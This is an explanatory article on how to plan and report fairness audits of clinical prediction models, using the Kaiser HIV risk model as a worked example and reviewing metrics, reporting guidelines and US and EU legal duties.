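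Rountree and colleagues found no fairness metrics in the 45 papers partly because they did not count comparisons of AUC between sexes or races, which were "somewhat common". Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) do count them in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, so by their definition some of the 45 papers did report a fairness metric. The selection also favoured older papers, which had had more time to collect citations. When Rountree and colleagues searched PubMed in January 2025 for "fairness" and "risk prediction", they found five papers on new models that made fairness metrics a central part of the evaluation.

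Fairness researchers often use metrics that compare performance between groups. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of their work, counted 184 uses. But most of the influential papers that introduce new models don't use these metrics.

Rountree and colleagues blame a lack of diverse data and confusion about which metric to use. In 13 of the 14 heart disease papers with data on race or ethnicity, more than half of the people belonged to one group. An audit can still be possible with such data if the dataset is large. One British COVID-19 study had over nine million records, and more than 85% of the people were White or of unknown ethnicity. Even if only 10% belonged to other groups, that would be 900,000 people. A more basic problem is that 16 of the 24 papers with data on race, ethnicity or ancestry did not explain how it was measured.

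### Choosing from 63 metrics

Developers reporting on fairness have too many metrics to choose from. The final version of the review by Matos and colleagues, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), found 63 metrics in 42 studies. Researchers had designed only 19 for health care, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness.

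In the earlier version, Matos and colleagues judged which metrics were worth using:

| What the metric compares between groups | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Recommended | Measures ranking without a threshold |
| Calibration | Use with caution | Needs a calibration plot for each group |
| Sensitivity | Useful alongside the false positive rate | Depends on a threshold that may be arbitrary |
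| Lowest sensitivity in any group | Use with caution | Suits the aim of helping the worst-off group |
| Subgroup net benefit | Promising | Needs more testing |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate combined in one figure | Inadvisable | Hard to interpret |
| Accuracy | Inadvisable | Does not separate missed cases from false alarms |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Inadvisable | Favours groups with a higher base rate |

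One recommendation is to give priority to metrics that need no threshold, because thresholds are often arbitrary. This is sensible before a clinic adopts the model. Once a clinic uses a threshold, a model with a good AUC and good calibration can still have a large sensitivity gap between patient groups, so a fairness report should also include each group's sensitivity.

A fairness report should also give each group's result alongside the gap between groups. Matos and colleagues point out that AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, though the gap is 0.10 in both cases.

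### What to write down before seeing the results

The first page of a fairness report should describe the decision that the model informs and the threshold for acting on it. The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research notes that no established level of HIV risk makes someone a candidate for PrEP, so the Kaiser team had to choose a threshold. Readers need to know why the auditor chose a particular threshold, and that the auditor did so before seeing each group's results.

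*Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction* gives two cut-offs for its women's model. The looser one has a sensitivity of 83% and the stricter one 42%. If 1 in 1,000 women were a case, the looser cut-off would produce about 220 false alarms for each case found, and the stricter one about 70. An auditor who was free to choose which figures to report could make the model look better than it is by quoting the sensitivity from the looser cut-off and the false alarms from the stricter one.

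The plan should also list the groups, the reason for choosing each one, and the source of the labels. It should state the standard the model has to meet, such as a minimum sensitivity for every group or a maximum acceptable gap between groups. The auditor should date the plan, identify the version of the model, and publish the plan or file it with someone outside the team.

The plan should also specify a comparison with current practice, because a model with a large gap may still be better than what it replaces. MDedge News reports that using only MSM status and a history of sexually transmitted infections would have predicted 32% of HIV cases in the Kaiser validation, while the model found 39%. It does not report how many of the 14 women the simpler rule found. If the rule found three, replacing it with the model would have lowered sensitivity for women while raising it overall.

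A fairness report should also identify who did the audit. Barocas and colleagues note that people may trust an outside evaluation more, but outsiders often have fewer resources and can see only a system's outputs. Developers know the system better, though a damaging result may be awkward for them. A hospital could have its own staff do the analysis and ask an outside statistician to check it against the plan.

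### What to report for each group

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Number of patients, cases and flagged patients | A percentage does not show how much data it rests on |
| Cases found, as a count and as a percentage with its interval | Other researchers can check the figure and combine it with their own |
| False alarms per case found | A model can reach high sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone |
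| AUC within the group | It helps to distinguish poor ranking from a badly placed threshold |
| Observed cases divided by predicted cases, with a calibration plot | Scores may be too low or too high for the whole group |
| Sensitivity gap from a named comparison group, with its interval | Readers cannot judge the gap reliably by checking whether two intervals overlap |
| Patients and cases with no group on record | The model may work worse for them |
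| Groups too small to assess | Readers may assume that a group missing from the table passed |
| What the clinic will do | Otherwise nobody has to act on the results |

The auditor calculates the number of predicted cases by adding up the predicted risks of everyone in the group. Suppose the predicted risks of all the women in a validation study add up to 7, and 14 of them become cases. The ratio of observed to predicted cases is 2, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 3.4, so the model probably understates women's risk. Fourteen cases are enough to detect an error of this size, but too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. The plot is still needed, because predicted risks that are too high for some women and too low for others can add up to the right total.

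Readers can work out how wrong the main result could be if a report includes counts for patients with no recorded group. For example, a model might find 20 of 30 cases (67%) among patients recorded as Black and 2 of 10 cases among patients with no recorded race. If the eight missed patients with no recorded race were all Black and the two found were not, sensitivity for Black patients would be 20 of 38, or 53%. If only the two found were Black, it would be 22 of 32, or 69%, so the 67% calculated without these ten patients is close to the top of the possible range.

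If a group has too few cases for an adequate estimate, the auditor can enter "not assessed" in the table and give the number of cases needed. The table should still show the raw counts where privacy rules allow. The auditor should also say whether the missing result limits how staff may use the model. For example, a hospital with only two cases among transgender patients might tell doctors not to be reassured when the model doesn't flag one of these patients.

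The same applies to a group in which the model has clearly failed. After a result like Kaiser's, a health system could write that doctors will raise PrEP with women regardless of the model's score, that a named person is responsible for finding a better method, and that the audit will be repeated after a fixed number of new female cases. A list of flags needs a plan for action. By Kaiser's own account, few of the patients the model rated as high risk received PrEP during the study period.

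The audit needs repeating because models tend to get worse as patients and medical practice change. Matos and colleagues warn that performance may decline first for groups that initially benefit less from a model, which researchers call "fairness drift".

### A specimen table

The table below applies this format to the Kaiser validation. The counts come from Kaiser's account and MDedge News, and the intervals for sensitivity and the gap were calculated from those counts. "Not given" means that neither source provides the figure.

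| | Everyone | Men | Women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 606,701 | Slightly under half | Slightly over half | Not given |
| Cases | 83 | 69 | 14 | Not given |
| Patients flagged | 13,463 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Cases found | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 39% (29% to 49%) | 46% (35% to 58%) | 0% (0% to 22%) | Cannot be calculated |
| False alarms per case found | 420 | At most 420 | No cases found | No cases found |
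| AUC (95% interval) | 0.84 (0.80 to 0.89) | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Observed/predicted cases | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Gap from men (95% interval) | | | 46 points (22 to 58) | Cannot be calculated |
| Patients with no race on record | Not given | Not given | Not given | |

The most useful missing figure is the number of women the model flagged. Everyone above the threshold had a predicted three-year risk of at least 0.2%. If the model flagged 3,000 women and their predicted risks were correct, at least six cases would be expected among them over three years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 400. Seeing none would therefore almost certainly mean that the flagged women's scores were too high and that the model was picking out the wrong women. If it flagged only 300, seeing no cases would be unremarkable, and the likelier problem would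 be that almost no women reached the threshold. (Follow-up of less than three years would lower the expected number of cases in both examples.) A health system might lower the threshold if almost no women reached it, but that would be a poor response if the model was flagging the wrong women.

The column for Black women is almost empty. According to Kaiser's account, the model did well for Black patients, but no counts are given, so readers can't tell how many Black patients became cases or how many of them were women. We can be sure of the zero in that column only because the model found no cases among women of any race.

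Kaiser also reports that the model performs less well for new members and people who rarely seek care, because their records contain less information. A fairness report should show results for these patients in a separate column. If women's records contained more or less information than men's, these results would also help explain the gap in performance between the sexes.

### Do long tables create false alarms?

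A statistician might object that, with 12 groups and five measures, this format produces 60 results, a few of which are likely to look alarming by chance. A hospital could then waste money fixing a problem that does not exist, or abandon a useful model.

Separating a few planned tests from the rest of the table is better than leaving most groups out, which would reduce false alarms but also hide real failures. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance and aim for conclusive evidence, from exploratory ones, which can suggest hypotheses for later tests. They think confirmatory evaluations are most feasible for a small number of especially important groups, and that most well-known evaluations of AI systems are really exploratory.

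For an HIV model, the auditor might plan three tests, comparing women with men, Black patients with White patients, and Black women with everyone else. The difference between men and women in the Kaiser validation would easily be significant even after a Bonferroni correction. All other groups would appear in an exploratory table with counts and intervals but no conclusions. If one of them had strikingly low sensitivity, the auditor would add it to the planned tests for the next set of patients.

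Barocas and colleagues also say that a confirmatory evaluation must account for every other factor that could affect performance. An auditor does need to do this to claim that sex itself explains a gap. But a hospital often needs to establish only that the model misses more women than men at the threshold in use. This finding remains true, and still matters to the women, even if their age or the length of their records explains the gap.

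Exploratory results can also justify precautions before they are confirmed. If a model fails to predict four of five deaths in a small group, the hospital can tell doctors and ask them to be careful while it collects more data. Withdrawing the model or changing its thresholds would need better evidence, because either step could harm other patients.

### What the guidelines ask for

The main reporting guideline for prediction models is the *TRIPOD+AI statement* by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024). Its 27-item checklist replaces a 2015 version and applies to both regression and machine learning. The team started with 65 candidate items and used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions, to help decide which to keep.

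The TRIPOD+AI glossary defines fair models as ones that "do not discriminate against individuals or groups of individuals" on the basis of attributes such as age, race, sex or socioeconomic status. Under its checklist, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including results for key subgroups, and describe anything they did to make the model fairer. Researchers choose the subgroups themselves, and the checklist sets no minimum number of cases. A paper could therefore meet it by giving results for men, women, Black patients and White patients, without giving any for Black women.

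None of the 45 papers that Rountree and colleagues reviewed could have followed TRIPOD+AI, because their search ended in November 2023 and the guideline came out in April 2024. The review therefore cannot show whether the guideline has improved reporting. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a way to score how completely papers follow the checklist, which should make it possible to compare papers from before and after the guideline fairly.

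A completely reported study can still be unreliable. For example, an audit could report its result for 14 women in full but have too few cases to support a conclusion about them. PROBAST+AI, a companion tool by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), helps readers judge the quality of a model's development and the risk of bias in its evaluation. It covers four topics: the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome, and the analysis. Readers can also consider each topic group by group, for example by asking whether doctors diagnosed the outcome equally thoroughly in women and men.

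The STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group published in 2024, deal mainly with the datasets behind medical AI. The recommendations are that data providers document which groups are present or missing, and that data users consider which groups a tool might harm and examine its performance for those groups. The advice to data users is close to choosing groups in advance.

Matos and colleagues think that TRIPOD+AI, STANDING Together and a third guideline, FUTURE-AI, are cautious about defining fairness and give few specifics about which metrics to use. This caution is reasonable because a single compulsory metric would suit some clinical decisions and not others. But the guidelines could, without settling how to define fairness, require reports to give the numbers of patients, cases, flagged patients and correctly flagged cases in each group at a stated threshold. Readers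 could then calculate sensitivity, false alarms and most other measures at that threshold.

### What the law requires of developers

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Their technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is intended to be used, and the instructions for users must include these results "when appropriate". The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This makes it somewhat easier to audit groups whose membership is not normally recorded.

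These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly until August 2028, so developers need to check which date now applies to their product.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction models as medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers submit performance results for subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and race. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and many clinical prediction models never undergo FDA review. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, if the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA has considered subgroups for longer in drug research, and Barocas and colleagues cite its requirement that clinical trials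 report results separately by race, gender and age.

Since January 2025, a separate American rule has required companies that sell certified health record software to give users access to 31 kinds of information about any predictive tool they supply with it. These include how the developer tried to make the tool fair and how fair it was in tests, although for tests on outside data the developer may state that no information is available. The rule does not specify a fairness metric or a list of groups. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements. A hospital should check the current rule before relying on it, and can in any case ask for the information in its contract with the supplier.

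### What the law requires of hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in American health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scoring charts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

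The Kaiser HIV model would fall under this duty because its predictors included sex and Black race. A model without any of the listed inputs would not, even if its sensitivity for women were zero. The general ban on discrimination would still cover that model, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem. This is an odd criterion, because removing sex or ethnicity from a model can make its predictions worse for the people concerned.

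The rule does not define a reasonable effort in detail, and it does not require hospitals to calculate or publish sensitivity for any group. When the health department issued the rule, it said it might consider a hospital's size and resources, what the developer had told the hospital, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A dated fairness report would be useful evidence of such a process. It could also show that the hospital found a failure and did nothing about it, which is another reason to record what the hospital decided in response to the results.

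The rule originally treated discrimination based on gender identity as a form of sex discrimination. A federal court in Mississippi struck down that part in October 2025, which weakened the legal case for auditing models by gender identity just as federal agencies were ceasing to collect data on it.

None of these laws explicitly requires results for intersectional groups. A developer or hospital could report results for women and for Black patients without reporting any for Black women. But the Section 1557 rule prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability "or any combination thereof". The court in the General Motors case refused to consider a claim that combined race and sex. Under the Section 1557 rule, a Black woman could bring such a claim against a hospital, even though the hospital had no explicit duty to measure how well its model worked for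 Black women.
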